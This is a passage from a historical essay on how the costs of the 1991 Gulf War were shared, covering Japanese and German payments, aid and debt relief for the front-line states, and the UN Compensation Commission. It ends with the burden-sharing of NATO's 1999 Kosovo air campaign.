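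Most of these numbers are approximate. Weitsman (2010), in *Wartime Alliances versus Coalition Warfare*, puts the Saudi force at around 50,000, half the figure in the table. The Deseret News reported 19 Saudis killed before the ground offensive, one more than the compilation lists for the whole war. The table adds up to 462 deaths, while the National Army Museum in London gives 345 for the coalition, probably because compilers disagree about which accidents to include. These discrepancies don't change the main contrast, since Japan and Germany had no combat deaths.

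According to Weitsman, friendly fire caused nearly a quarter of American casualties, and *Online Memorials* attributes nine of the British deaths to it.

A state could also take risks without attacking anyone. Turkey let American aircraft bomb Iraq from its bases and kept about 100,000 troops on the Iraqi border, where they tied down an estimated 120,000 Iraqi soldiers. These figures come from *Keeping an Eye on the Allies* (Silverstein, 1991), a scorecard for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. In late January, terrorists attacked American and Saudi offices in three Turkish cities.

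### Japan

Article 9 of Japan's constitution, which dates from the American occupation after 1945, renounces war. Japanese governments interpreted it as limiting the military, the Self-Defense Forces (SDF), to defending Japanese territory. The SDF had never even joined a United Nations peacekeeping mission. Prime Minister Toshiki Kaifu was in a weak position to change this because he had no faction of his own in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, and the party had lost its majority in the upper house of the Diet in 1989.

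Bush telephoned Japan's prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, on 14 August 1990 and asked for Japanese personnel to clear mines and deliver supplies. According to Nelidov's *Foreign Policy Decision Making in Japan During the Gulf War* (2023), the government promised civilian ships and aircraft and a medical team of about 100 on 29 August, but then found that nobody in Japan was ready to go. On 30 August it announced $1 billion in aid. The Foreign Ministry had suggested $2 billion to $3 billion, but the Finance Ministry had argued for less.

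Nobuo Ishihara, a senior official, listened in when Kaifu told Bush about the $1 billion. He recalled in The Japan Times (2001) that Bush said "Thank you" in a disappointed tone and hung up. "We had thought we were offering a pretty good amount," Ishihara said. In a Kyodo news agency poll of Japanese voters, 59 per cent were satisfied with the first package, 22 per cent thought it excessive and 16 per cent thought it too small. In the same poll, 83 per cent opposed sending the SDF.

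Kaifu responded to the demand for people with the United Nations Peace Cooperation Bill. The Foreign Ministry had less than a month to draft it, while his party argued over whether soldiers could go. Kaifu first wanted a purely civilian corps. Ichiro Ozawa, the party's secretary-general, thought the constitution already allowed the SDF to go if the UN had approved the operation. The compromise would have put SDF members into a separate organisation for non-combat work such as transport and medical care. Opposition parties and doves in Kaifu's party rejected it, and the bill failed in the Diet in November.

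Officials then looked for ways to help without a new law. Tadokoro's *Japanese Diplomacy and the First Gulf War* describes how the government's legal bureau objected that carrying weapons for the coalition would be part of using force. The trade ministry objected that even trucks would count as arms exports, although Japan did later supply some. Companies and unions did not want to send civilians where the SDF could not go. The government could still give money, and it restricted part of that to "non-lethal" equipment.

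In 1991, the Japanese government imposed temporary surcharges on corporate tax and on oil to pay for its second, much larger pledge. In March, when politicians were proposing further aid for rebuilding, The Christian Science Monitor's *Even After the Gulf War, Japan Debates Its World Role* reported that officials worried the public would not support higher taxes to help Kuwait, one of the world's richest countries.

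That month the Kuwaiti government published a letter thanking the countries of the coalition. It left out Japan, a remarkable omission given that Japan had contributed $13 billion. Nelidov calls Japan the largest contributor after the United States and Kuwait, but this overlooks Saudi Arabia.

In April, after the ceasefire, Japan sent minesweepers to the Gulf. They were not built for such a long voyage and took over a month to cover the 6,000 nautical miles. More than 500 personnel cleared mines from June to September. The work was dangerous, but the Japanese public generally supported it, despite having firmly opposed sending the SDF the previous August. Opinion probably changed because the fighting had ended and clearing mines no longer meant joining a war.

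### Germany

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, was less clear than Japan's. Tınas (2022), in *German Foreign Policy During the First Gulf Crisis*, sets out the two articles at issue. Article 87a provides for armed forces "for defence purposes," while Article 24 lets Germany join a system of collective security. The major parties had long agreed that the Basic Law ruled out operations outside NATO territory, although a government could have read Article 24 as permission to fight under a UN mandate. The political scientist Harald Müller called the parties' reading "an unequivocal interpretation of ambiguous legal language."

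*Beyond Weltpolitik, Self-Containment and Civilian Power* (Hellmann 1999) shows that German leaders considered sending forces to the Gulf. Within a week of an informal American request, sources in the defence ministry told the press that the navy could leave in seven to ten days. Chancellor Helmut Kohl hinted that he would send forces if other European states did so jointly. His foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, firmly opposed this. On 20 August 1990, Kohl, Genscher and the defence minister agreed to send no troops to the Gulf and to keep the traditional reading of the Basic Law. Leaders of the Social Democrats, the main opposition party, supported the decision the same evening.

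Genscher also feared that sending troops would help opponents of the Two-Plus-Four Treaty in Moscow. The treaty settled the terms of German unification, and the Soviet Union had not yet ratified it. Genscher (1995), in *Checkbook Diplomacy in 1991 (Retrospective Account, 1995)*, recalls his alarm when his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, resigned in December with a warning of dictatorship. The Soviet ambassador delivered the ratification document on 15 March 1991, two weeks after the fighting ended. Concern about ratification explains German restraint during the war at least as convincingly as the constitutional argument does. Italy, which had also fought on the losing side in the Second World War, promised eight Tornado warplanes in September 1990 and used them against Iraq.

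The hardest request for Germany to refuse came from Turkey, a NATO ally. In December 1990 Turkey asked for a NATO rapid-reaction force that already included a German squadron, and Germany sent 18 Alpha Jets and about 200 soldiers. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Luftwaffe Draws Flak in Its Turkey Excursion* (1991) that the jets were based about 240 miles from the Iraqi border and had a combat range of only 150 miles when fully loaded. Kohl's government stressed these figures to reassure the public.

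Even so, the deployment set off a quarrel about NATO's mutual defence clause. American aircraft were likely to bomb Iraq from Turkish bases. German opposition politicians and some members of the governing parties argued that if Iraq struck back, Turkey would be suffering the consequences of an offensive operation, and Germany would have no automatic duty to defend it. The government promised to fight only in case of "a clear aggression" and left open whether Iraqi retaliation would count.

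The German public made a similar distinction between approving of the war and taking part in it. In one poll taken after the bombing started, 81 per cent of Germans thought it right to use force against Saddam Hussein, but three-quarters rejected direct German involvement. About 250,000 people protested against the war in German cities in January 1991, according to DW's *Never again war*.

Germany gave about DM 18 billion in all, which Hellmann puts at almost a third of its annual defence budget. Genscher says DM 10.3 billion went to the United States, DM 800 million to Britain and DM 300 million to France. Conahan also reports a pledge of about $2.7 billion in military assistance to Turkey, Israel and Britain. Iraq was firing missiles at Israel, which made German companies' involvement in Iraq's weapons programmes especially embarrassing.

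These sums only partly include some of Germany's most useful help. Much of the American and British armour that fought in the Gulf had been stationed in Germany. From November 1990, almost 900 German freight trains and 450 Rhine boats helped carry it to port within a few weeks. After the fighting, Germany also sent minesweepers, which left Crete for the Gulf on 11 March 1991 under the label of humanitarian aid.

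In July 1991 the German government introduced a one-year 7.5 per cent surcharge on income and corporate tax. It cited the Gulf War and the costs of unification and aid to Eastern Europe, so the share of the surcharge that paid for the war cannot be separated out.

### The charge of shirking

American critics complained that the rich allies gave too little and that money was a poor substitute for soldiers. The first complaint was strongest in September 1990. In *Our Ounce of Prevention Saves the Allies Billions*, published in the Los Angeles Times, Kerry Abelson and Graham Allison wrote that Japan and Germany both "seek to shirk their fair share of the costs." They quoted Senator Sam Nunn, who called the two governments' responses "absolutely ridiculous." A senior German official had just said that the deployment was mainly American and "should be paid for by one nation."

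Abelson and Allison tried to calculate what the allies owed based on what they stood to gain. Oil had cost about $20 a barrel before the invasion. They thought that if Iraq had kept Kuwait and intimidated its neighbours, it could have pushed the price to $50 or more. Each extra dollar per barrel would cost importing countries $7 billion a year. Using the oil shock of 1979 as a guide, they estimated that the troops in Saudi Arabia were saving Japan nearly $150 billion in oil costs.

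This is Lindahl's principle of payment by benefit, and the usual difficulty is that nobody knows the benefit. Here the estimate depends on how far Iraq could have raised oil prices and for how long. The United States also imported oil, so the same method would have assigned it a large share of the bill. Weitsman cites Katsuaki Terasawa and William Gates, who concluded the opposite, arguing that American lobbying led Germany and Japan to contribute more than their benefits warranted.

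The German government soon dropped the argument that the bill was America's alone. On 15 September, Kohl pledged about $2 billion and said that American forces "are also defending our interests." According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bonn Hikes Aid for Gulf Effort to $2 Billion*, he also said he regretted that the constitution kept him from sending troops. Baker replied that for a unified Germany "being more means doing more."

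As the pledges of money grew, the complaint about the lack of soldiers became more important. Silverstein wrote on 4 February 1991 that "Americans will do most of the dying." He called the German aircraft in Turkey "third-string" and said that Japan had paid only after "arm-twisting." He also held German companies largely responsible for Iraq's missiles and poison gas. That month, Nozomu Yoshitomi, a Japanese army major, was taking part in war games with American officers in Tokyo. He told The Japan Times (2015) that the Americans asked how Japan could be a true ally if it had not sent troops, while a television showed Japanese soldiers making ice sculptures for a snow festival.

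Defenders of the Japanese and German governments replied that the two countries had given enormous sums for a war they had not chosen. Takako Doi, who led Japan's Socialist Party, said that the United States was "behaving unilaterally." Her charge was hard to maintain after the Security Council authorised force in November, but neither Japan nor Germany had decided on the offensive. Genscher called Germany a reliable partner that had paid on time, and the accounts support him. By the end of July 1991, Germany had delivered all but $18 million of its pledge to the United States, well ahead of Saudi Arabia and Kuwait.

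The critics were right that Japan and Germany had been slow and had raised their offers under pressure. But some critics made contradictory demands. Silverstein complained that the allies were leaving the burden to the United States, and concluded that it should make the key decisions about the war and put its own interests first. A government that has no part in the decisions has less reason to risk its soldiers, and can fairly ask why it should pay.

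### What the money bought

Payment gave Tokyo no say in when the war would start. On 14 January 1991, three days before the bombing, Baker privately told Japan's foreign minister, Taro Nakayama, that American blood would be shed. This was effectively Japan's notice of the attack, according to the cables and former officials cited by Free Malaysia Today. The news cannot have been a great surprise, since the UN's public deadline for Iraq to withdraw expired the next day, but Baker was informing Japan rather than consulting it. After the war, Nelidov writes, Nakayama was not even invited to a Washington summit that his European counterparts attended.

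Germany was no more successful when Foreign Minister Hans-Dietrich Genscher tried to halt what he called the "war automatism." His government supported last-minute French and Soviet attempts at mediation, but these failed and the war went ahead on the American timetable.

Japan and Germany could influence how their own money was used. According to Conahan's figures, Japan reserved $961 million of its contribution for transport and Germany $272 million. No other contributor attached conditions. Their conditions allowed the two governments to tell voters that they were paying for ships and not for bombs, but can have made little difference to the war, because any cash the Pentagon saved on transport was available for something else.

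Saudi Arabia had far more influence. American troops had gone there at King Fahd's request, and the ground offensive would have been very difficult without Saudi territory. Within two weeks of the invasion, American and Saudi officers set up a joint planning directorate. The American headquarters moved into the Saudi defence ministry's building. The coalition had two parallel commands so that Arab and Islamic troops could serve under Saudi rather than American leadership. For a time the Saudis also had operational control of French ground forces, while British forces came under American control.

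Saudi wishes also affected American soldiers' daily lives. Commanders banned alcohol, set a dress code for civilian clothes and monitored American military broadcasts to avoid giving offence. The Saudis made a concession too, letting American servicewomen drive on duty.

Riyadh's influence over the offensive itself is less clear. Weitsman describes a planning team with members from the United States, Britain, Egypt and France, in which the Americans did much of the work. Bush decided when to stop the ground war. But when the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, met Iraqi generals on 3 March to settle the ceasefire terms, the Saudi commander, Prince Khalid bin Sultan, sat beside him, and no Japanese or German officer was at the table.

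Saudi Arabia's influence probably came more from its bases and troops than from its money. Kuwait paid almost as much, but its exiled government had no territory to offer and no comparable place in the command. Egypt had an officer in the planning team although it was receiving aid. Washington needed Germany's ports and railways because so many forces were passing through them, but there is little sign that Bonn tried to bargain with this access, perhaps because it had just relied on American support for unification.

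Paying gave Japan and Germany some protection from their critics in Congress, who would have had a much stronger case if the two countries had refused.

### Later changes in the law

In August 1990, German party leaders agreed to work towards amending the Basic Law so that troops could join UN operations, but they never agreed on the amendment. Instead, the government sent forces on missions in the Balkans, which it described as humanitarian, and the parties disputed whether these were legal. In July 1994, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that German forces could operate outside NATO territory within international organisations, provided that the Bundestag consented. The ruling covered both collective security organisations, like the UN, and collective defence organisations, like NATO.

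The ruling weakens the claim that Germany had been legally unable to fight in 1991, because the court found the necessary permission in an unchanged text. It does not show that Kohl was insincere, since he could not have known how the court would rule. Joining the fighting would also have meant defying both his foreign minister and most voters. In March 1999, German aircraft took part in NATO's attack on Yugoslavia.

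Japan made a smaller change. In June 1992 the Diet passed the International Peace Cooperation Law, which let the Self-Defense Forces take part in UN peacekeeping under strict conditions. The Socialists obstructed the bill, dragging out the voting to 66 hours. Army engineers then went to Cambodia, where a Japanese UN volunteer and a Japanese police officer were killed. Prime Minister Kiichi Miyazawa resisted calls to bring the soldiers home. But the law did not cover enforcement, so it would not have allowed Japan to fight in another Gulf War.

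Tadokoro thinks humiliation drove this change. He compares Japan's diplomatic setback with its defeat in 1945 and says the country looked like a broken cash machine that gave out money whenever someone hit it. He argues that Japan's security policy would not have developed as it did without the frustration that followed.

Others believe the humiliation has been exaggerated and that politicians who already wanted to send troops abroad have used it. Some evidence supports this view. Ozawa was urging Kaifu to deploy the SDF in August 1990, more than six months before Kuwait's letter, and some hawks in the party saw the crisis as a "once in a lifetime opportunity." The Foreign Ministry had already asked experts to study peacekeeping in 1982. Foreign opinion was also less contemptuous than the story suggests. A British envoy who criticised Japan's role nonetheless called its contributions "far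 from negligible," according to archives reported by Japan Today.

But most likely, the humiliation was real, not simply an invention of the hawks, and gave Ozawa's side a much better argument for something it already wanted. Yoshitomi still remembered the shame almost 25 years later. Not all of the Japanese right welcomed the chance to send troops, either. Many traditional nationalists saw the war as an American affair and resented being pressed to help.

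## Compensation for bystander states and charges on Iraq

The allies' payments to Washington covered only American costs. Shortly after the invasion of Kuwait, the UN Security Council banned trade with Iraq, which also hurt Iraq's trading partners. American officials described Turkey, Jordan and Egypt as "front-line states" because all three lost heavily from the embargo and their cooperation mattered.

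Jordan told the Security Council that it could lose $1.56 billion, according to MEES's *Jordan Estimates Cost of Crisis at $1.56bn* (1990). The estimate covered lost exports, transit fees, cheap oil, money sent home by workers abroad, debt repayments and aid. Some private economists thought $3.5 billion was more accurate.

### Aid to the front-line states

The United States set up the Gulf Crisis Financial Coordination Group to raise money for these countries. Hansard (1991) records a British minister's description of the group to Parliament. The US Treasury chaired and staffed it, and any government that gave aid could join. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank attended as advisers. The group had no connection with the United Nations. The Treasury was therefore organising this aid while Brady, its secretary, asked some of the same governments to pay for American forces.

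By 5 November 1990, donors had committed $10.4 billion to the three states, according to Hansard (1990). By mid-January the total had risen to $13.4 billion, but only $10.5 billion of this was for Egypt, Jordan and Turkey. Nearly all the growth had gone to other countries. Conahan gave the position on 10 May 1991, in billions of dollars:

| Donors | Pledged | Paid | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
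| Gulf states | 9.8 | 6.7 | 68% |
| European Community and its members | 3.2 | 1.2 | 38% |
| Japan | 2.6 | 0.8 | 31% |
| Others | 0.5 | 0.2 | 34% |
| Total | 16.1 | 8.9 | 55% |

About $11.4 billion of the pledges was for the front-line states. The other recipients included Bangladesh, Morocco, Pakistan and Syria, which had troops in the coalition.

The money arrived more slowly than the payments to Washington. By the end of October 1991, donors had paid $10.6 billion of the $16.2 billion then pledged, or 65 per cent, according to GAO. Two weeks later the United States had received 94 per cent of what its allies had promised it. Some of the delay probably arose because donors release project aid as the work proceeds.

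The aid consisted of grants to pay for imports, grants for projects, and concessional loans, which carry easier terms than commercial loans. MERIP (1991) listed some of the offers to Egypt. France promised $50 million in emergency funds and a $143 million concessional loan. Germany promised $135 million to finance imports and a $159 million loan, and it released $365 million in project loans that it had blocked because Egypt was behind on its debts. The United States did not directly increase its aid to Egypt but gave more of it as cash.

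Adding loans to grants overstates how generous the aid was. In December 1990, Japan lent Jordan $83 million for 25 years at 2.9 per cent, with no repayments for the first seven years (MEES's *Recent Aid Agreements* (1990)). Assuming equal instalments after the seventh year and that Jordan would otherwise have borrowed at 10 per cent, the loan was worth about as much as a $45 million grant.

Governments whose cooperation mattered less to the coalition had a weaker claim to compensation. According to an internal note in the World Bank's *Gulf Crisis* file, Egypt, Jordan and Turkey had "received most attention" although the crisis had seriously affected many other developing countries.

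### Egypt's debt

Egypt received the largest side payment, as debt relief. It owed the United States about $7 billion for weapons. American law let President Bush cancel this debt if the other main holders of Egypt's military debt agreed to comparable cuts. In his *Presidential Determination on Egyptian Foreign Military Sales (FMS) Debt* (1990), dated 27 December, Bush found that they did not agree. He cancelled the debt anyway, calling this "essential to the success of Desert Shield."

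The United States forgave Egypt $6.73 billion in debt, according to MEES's *US AID Report Details US Debt Forgiveness to Egypt* (1991). Egypt had already fallen behind on $855 million of it, so Washington had little reason to expect full repayment.

Egypt had already sent troops to Saudi Arabia months before Bush signed the debt relief, which American officials called a reward for joining the coalition and the embargo. But they had announced the plan in advance, which gave Egypt a reason to stay in the coalition. The plan also led Israel, which owed $4.6 billion and was keeping a low profile in the crisis, to demand equal treatment. Its finance minister, Yitzhak Modai, said it was "ridiculous" for Egypt alone to get a waiver, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel Demands Equal Treatment if U.S. Forgives Egypt's Arms Debt*.

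Other creditors gave Egypt even more. In October 1990, the Gulf monarchies wrote off $7 billion and added new loans and grants (MEES, *GCC States Put Together Major Aid Package for Egypt*, 1990). On 25 May 1991, the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments, agreed new terms for $21.2 billion of Egyptian debt. It forgave about $10 billion, roughly half of what Egypt owed its members, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Creditors Cut Egypt’s Debt*.

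The Paris Club granted Egypt debt relief after the war, with economic conditions. Egypt had agreed on economic reforms with the IMF the week before. The Paris Club's *Egypt* (1991) shows that Egypt also had to make quarterly deposits at the French central bank for three years, and that the creditors could void the deal if Egypt missed payments to them. The 17 creditors included Austria, Finland and Switzerland, so countries that had kept out of the fighting shared the cost of rewarding Egypt.

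Together, these write-offs come to nearly $24 billion, more than any ally gave the United States for the war, although much of the debt was probably worth less than its face value. More than thirty years later, Egyptian commentators cited the Gulf War write-off when calling for new debt relief, according to Alhurra's *Egypt’s Battle with Debt*.

### Jordan

Jordan stayed out of the coalition. King Hussein said Iraq should leave Kuwait, but he criticised the American campaign, and his country kept importing Iraqi oil. Many of his subjects were Palestinians who supported Saddam Hussein.

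Saudi Arabia punished Jordan directly. According to the Washington Institute, the Saudis first refused Baker's appeals to help Jordan, then cut off oil that had met almost half of its needs. They also blocked Jordanian produce from reaching the Gulf and expelled most of Jordan's diplomats. American officials avoided an open break with Jordan but stopped naming it among the front-line countries that needed aid.

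American policy was less consistent. In October 1990, after Jordanian officials said they were fully observing the embargo, Congress approved $35 million in economic aid (Los Angeles Times (1990)). Military goods were also reportedly passing through Jordan to Iraq. GAO's *Jordan* (1992) found that officials approved 12 more arms sales to the country despite a State Department hold on new ones. The department did not suspend all export licences until 6 February 1991. The suspension lasted one month, and military depots kept delivering equipment to Jordan's shipping agent during that time.

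Jordan therefore lost Saudi support but still received some Western and Japanese aid. The donors wanted to compensate the countries that lost the most from the embargo, including Jordan, but also to pay countries for helping the coalition, and these aims conflicted in Jordan's case. Washington also wanted Jordan to remain stable, which probably explains why it punished the king so half-heartedly.

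### The UN Compensation Commission

While donors were compensating states for the embargo, the Security Council made Iraq liable for the damage from its invasion. *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council* (Gaffey, 2022) is the final account of how this worked.

In resolution 687 of April 1991, the Council declared Iraq liable for any direct loss, damage (including environmental damage) or injury that its invasion and occupation of Kuwait had caused to foreign governments, people and companies. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it take binding measures for international peace. Iraq expressly accepted its liability. On 20 May the Council created a fund and the UN Compensation Commission to run it.

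Iraq's liability was therefore settled before anyone filed a claim. The Commission only had to decide whether each loss was real, whether it resulted directly from the invasion, and how much it was worth. Nineteen panels of experts examined the claims and recommended awards to a Governing Council, whose members were the states then on the Security Council. Iraq could comment on claims, and in some large cases it could argue its case at hearings, but nobody could appeal.

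The money came from a percentage of Iraq's oil export revenue:

| Period | Share of oil revenue |
|---|---|
| 1991 to 2000 | 30% |
| 2000 to 2003 | 25% |
| 2003 to 2014 | 5% |
| 2015 to 2017 | none |
| 2018 | 0.5% |
| 2019 | 1.5% |
| 2020 until the last payment | 3% |

The Security Council made the first cut to free money for Iraqi civilians' needs. It made the second in May 2003, in the resolution that lifted the sanctions after the American-led invasion overthrew Saddam Hussein. Payments stopped at the end of 2014 because Iraq was fighting the Islamic State group. Kuwait, which was still owed money, supported Iraq's request for the pause.

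Governments collected claims from their citizens and companies and passed them on to the Commission. It sorted them into six categories, from A to F:

| Category | Who claimed, and for what | Successful claims | Awarded, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | People who had to leave Iraq or Kuwait | 852,499 | 3,150 |
| B | People with serious injuries, or whose close relatives had died or suffered injury | 3,935 | 13 |
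| C | Individuals with losses up to $100,000 | 672,519 | 5,189 |
| D | Individuals with losses above $100,000 | 10,673 | 3,520 |
| E | Companies and state enterprises | 3,703 | 26,423 |
| F | Governments and international organisations, including environmental claims | 290 | 14,087 |
| Total | | 1,543,619 | 52,383 |

Claimants sought $352 billion in about 2.7 million claims, and the Commission awarded about 15 per cent of that amount. It could handle so many claims because it paid fixed sums for the simplest ones, $2,500 to a person who had fled and $5,000 to a family. Panels reviewed the larger claims individually. Running the Commission for three decades cost $426 million, less than 1 per cent of the awards.

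The Commission also paid individuals first. Claimants in categories D to F received nothing until it had paid each successful claimant in the first three categories up to $2,500. It had paid all the injury and death claims in full by the end of 1996, and the regular claims in categories A and C by September 2000. Companies and governments waited longer. In 2005 the Governing Council in effect ruled out interest on the awards, largely because there was not enough money.

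Kuwaiti claimants received $41.2 billion, or 79 per cent of the total. The largest award, $14.7 billion, went to the Kuwait Petroleum Corporation after retreating Iraqi troops set fire to oil wells (The Daily Tribune's *Iraq pays last chunk of $52.4 billion Gulf War reparations*). It was also the last to be settled, with a payment of $629 million on 13 January 2022.

The front-line states received money from this source too. The Commission awarded Egypt $1.9 billion, Jordan $1.5 billion and Turkey $342 million. About 90 per cent of the Egyptian awards were in categories A and C, while most of the Turkish money went to companies. Jordan's refusal to join the coalition did not count against its claimants, because the Commission judged claims by the losses suffered.

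### Military costs

The states that fought Iraq could not charge it for their military costs. The Governing Council of the United Nations Compensation Commission confirmed on 24 March 1994, in a one-sentence decision, *Military Costs* (1994), that the costs of the coalition's forces "are not eligible for compensation." American claimants received $740 million from Iraq, but nearly all of it went to companies and individuals.

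The decision gives no reasons, but one may have been the size of the military costs. The incremental cost to the United States alone, $61.1 billion, was more than the Commission eventually awarded in total. If the coalition had claimed its military costs, Kuwaiti companies and Egyptian workers would have had to compete with the US Treasury for the same oil money. Washington also had less need to claim, since its allies had covered most of its cost. Because military costs were excluded, the charge on Iraq did not reduce what Saudi Arabia, Japan and the other contributors had paid for the war.

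### Who paid for the weapons inspectors

Iraq did have to pay for one form of enforcement after the war. Resolution 687 required it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked that it did so. In resolution 699, also in 1991, the Security Council made Iraq liable for the full cost.

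Iraq did not pay at first. In August 1991, the Security Council offered to let it sell $1.6 billion of oil over six months, with the United Nations controlling the proceeds, but Iraq rejected the terms as too limited and as an infringement of its sovereignty. UNSCOM then had to rely on other governments. In June 1993 it paid for only 50 of its 140 posts, and governments lent the rest of the staff, according to the United Nations' *Fifth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1993). Governments could describe their help as an advance and ask Iraq to repay it later, but most of those that had replied by then said it was a gift.

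The Security Council then took Iraqi money that was already abroad. On 2 October 1992, in resolution 778, it ordered governments holding frozen Iraqi oil assets to transfer some of them to a UN escrow account. *Frozen Iraqi Oil Assets Seized to Pay UN Bills* (Aita, 1992) reported that no government had to transfer more than half of what it held, or more than $200 million, a ceiling that diplomats said would spread the burden. The money paid for relief in Iraq, compensation and weapons inspections, and the United Nations was to return it once Iraq sold oil. The vote was 14 to 0, with China abstaining.

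This brought in less than UNSCOM needed. In 1993 it signed a $24.6 million contract, its largest expense until then, to remove irradiated uranium fuel from Iraq, and expected the available funds to run out by late August. According to the United Nations' *Tenth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995), support in kind covered about two-thirds of the total cost in the first years. The rest, about $100 million in cash, came mainly from the frozen assets, with gifts from Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

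Germany, whose soldiers had stayed out of the war, supplied all the aircraft that carried inspectors into and around Iraq, and German crews flew them in what UNSCOM called "potentially dangerous conditions." But by December 1995 the frozen assets were almost gone, and UNSCOM's chairman had just toured the Gulf capitals to ask for money. Germany was about to withdraw one of its two transport planes and one of its three helicopters.

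Iraq's agreement to the oil-for-food programme solved the problem. From December 1996 Iraq could sell oil again, and buyers paid into an escrow account at the New York branch of a French bank (Congressional Research Service 2000). The United Nations divided up the money before Iraq had access to it. By December 2000, according to United Nations accounts, UNSCOM and its successor, UNMOVIC, had received $268.8 million. This averaged about $67 million a year, roughly three times UNSCOM's earlier cash budget. The Compensation Commission had received $11.05 billion.

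### Why Iraq paid, and what it cost civilians

Iraq had lost the war and accepted the ceasefire terms. It depended on oil, which it could legally export only by routes and to buyers that the United Nations could monitor. The Security Council could bind every government that held Iraqi assets or bought Iraqi oil, and no permanent member vetoed its doing so. A coalition acting without the Council would have had to persuade each of those governments separately.

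Even with these advantages, the Council could not force Iraq to sell oil. For more than five years, Saddam Hussein's government gave up most of its legal oil income rather than accept the terms. The Compensation Commission, which depended on a share of that income, had little to distribute.

Iraqi civilians suffered from that stalemate. In resolution 778, the UN Security Council (1992) blamed Iraq's refusal to sell oil, which it said "puts its civilian population at risk." Iraq had turned down money for food and medicine, but the Council shared responsibility because it had imposed the embargo and set the terms for oil sales. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* reports general agreement that oil-for-food substantially eased the suffering but did not end it.

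The embargo probably did more harm than the compensation charge, but the charge was large. By December 2000 the Compensation Commission had received $11.05 billion, more than twice the $4.65 billion set aside for Iraq's three northern provinces. At the 30 per cent rate, the Commission's share implies oil sales of about $37 billion. If the Council had charged 25 per cent from the beginning, about $1.8 billion more would have been available for other uses, including civilian needs. Cutting the rate helped Iraqis but made the remaining claimants wait longer for payment, without interest.

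About four-fifths of the compensation was still unpaid at the end of 2000, and much of it fell to the governments that followed Saddam Hussein. The 2003 resolution required them to keep paying for Saddam's invasion of Kuwait. They also inherited the cost of the inspectors, who had left Iraq just before the American-led invasion in March 2003. Iraq's government said UNMOVIC was still costing it $12 million a year, and its ambassador to the United Nations called UNMOVIC and the IAEA "irrelevant," according to RFE/RL. He asked for some $400 million in oil revenue the United Nations was still holding.

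## Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq: allies who rebuild and allies who are paid to join

In March 1999, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its president, Slobodan Milosevic, from driving ethnic Albanians out of the province of Kosovo. Each member paid for the aircraft it sent, under NATO's usual rule that costs lie where they fall. Unlike in the Gulf War, the United States did not tour other countries asking their governments for money, and there was no defeated oil exporter to charge.

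NATO leaders expected Milosevic to give in after two to four days. They made no plans for a longer campaign because American officials feared that some members would withdraw their support if they had to consider one. The bombing lasted 78 days, so the allies fought a much more expensive war than they had agreed to.

### The air war over Kosovo

Thirteen of NATO's 19 members sent aircraft, and the United States supplied more than 700 of the 1,055 aircraft. *NATO Burdensharing and Kosovo* (Ek, Bowman and colleagues), a report for Congress, gives the Pentagon's figures for the American share of all sorties and of intelligence and support flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* has a count of bombing missions from late in the campaign. The figures for refuelling and jamming come from *European Contributions to Operation Allied Force* (Peters, Johnson and colleagues, 2001),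 a RAND study for the US Air Force.

| Type of flight | American share |
|---|---|
| Bombing missions | 52% |
| All sorties | 62% |
| Support flights | 65–70% |
| Intelligence flights | 79% |
| Aerial refuelling | over 90% |
| Jamming of enemy radar | 100% |

The other allies flew almost half of the bombing missions, but they depended on American aircraft to refuel them and protect them from Yugoslav missiles.

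These percentages are less exact than they look. France flew 2,414 sorties, Britain 1,950, the Netherlands 1,252, Italy 1,081 and Germany 636. These add up to 7,333, about half of the 14,000 allied sorties implied by the Pentagon's figures. Seven smaller contingents probably did not fly the other half, so the true American share may be higher than 62 per cent. RAND's figure of more than 29,000 American sorties would put the share at over three-quarters of NATO's official total of 38,004, but the two counts are not comparable, because RAND included 11,480 transport flights and NATO's total leaves out transport from outside the region.

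Sorties also differ in value. The Yugoslav air force was no longer a significant threat after the first week, yet patrols against it made up about 16 per cent of all sorties, and Europeans flew most of these patrols. Peters and colleagues explain that many European fighters could not attack at night or in bad weather, and that patrolling let their governments show they were taking part. But German and Italian aircraft flew only 8 per cent of the missions against air defences and fired over 35 per cent of the munitions used in them.

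Only the United States, Britain and France sent aircraft that could drop precision-guided weapons. Such weapons made up 29 per cent of the munitions, according to the U.S. Air Force's *1999*, but RAND credits them with 70 per cent of the confirmed hits. British and French pilots had to stop when cloud hid the target, because they lacked weapons that worked in all weather. Some allied aircraft also had no secure radios, so Yugoslav units could hear the orders to attack them and hide in time.

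European governments owned 92 tankers but sent about 13, because NATO's process for requesting more was slow and members were slow to respond. This was one reason NATO depended on the United States, which sent more than 170. RAND calculated that if another war the size of the 1991 Gulf War had broken out at the same time, the American fleet would have been 78 tankers short.

The air war added $1.78 billion to American spending and $203 million to French spending, a ratio of almost nine to one, which is close to the ratio of their sorties. Denmark's share cost about $7 million. Germany reported $454 million up to September 1999, but this included humanitarian work and peacekeeping. Ek and colleagues warn against close comparisons because each government calculated added costs differently. The American figure excludes $2.1 billion that Congress voted to replace munitions and restore the readiness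 of other units. Italy's air bases and facilities in Greece and Hungary were essential to the campaign, but nobody put a price on them.

Every NATO member had a say in the 1999 Kosovo campaign, whatever it contributed, whereas Japan had paid billions toward the 1991 Gulf War and had no say in it. During the first weeks all 19 governments reviewed each target, and any of them could refuse it. The Netherlands opposed bombing the presidential palace in Belgrade because a Rembrandt hung on the first floor. France used its veto most often, particularly to protect Montenegro, which was less hostile to the West than Serbia. Refusing a target could increase the danger to other countries' pilots. The American air commander, Michael Short, complained that the French vetoes left missiles and interceptors in Montenegro that could attack his aircrews.

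### Who should pay for the peace

On 10 June 1999, the day the bombing stopped, President Clinton said that Europeans must provide most of the resources for restoring peace. European states supplied most of the peacekeepers, while the United States sent roughly 7,000 of an initial force of about 50,000. The World Bank and the European Community estimated that Kosovo would need $2.3 billion from abroad over four to five years, and Congress later limited American aid to 15 per cent of what all donors gave, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kosovo*.

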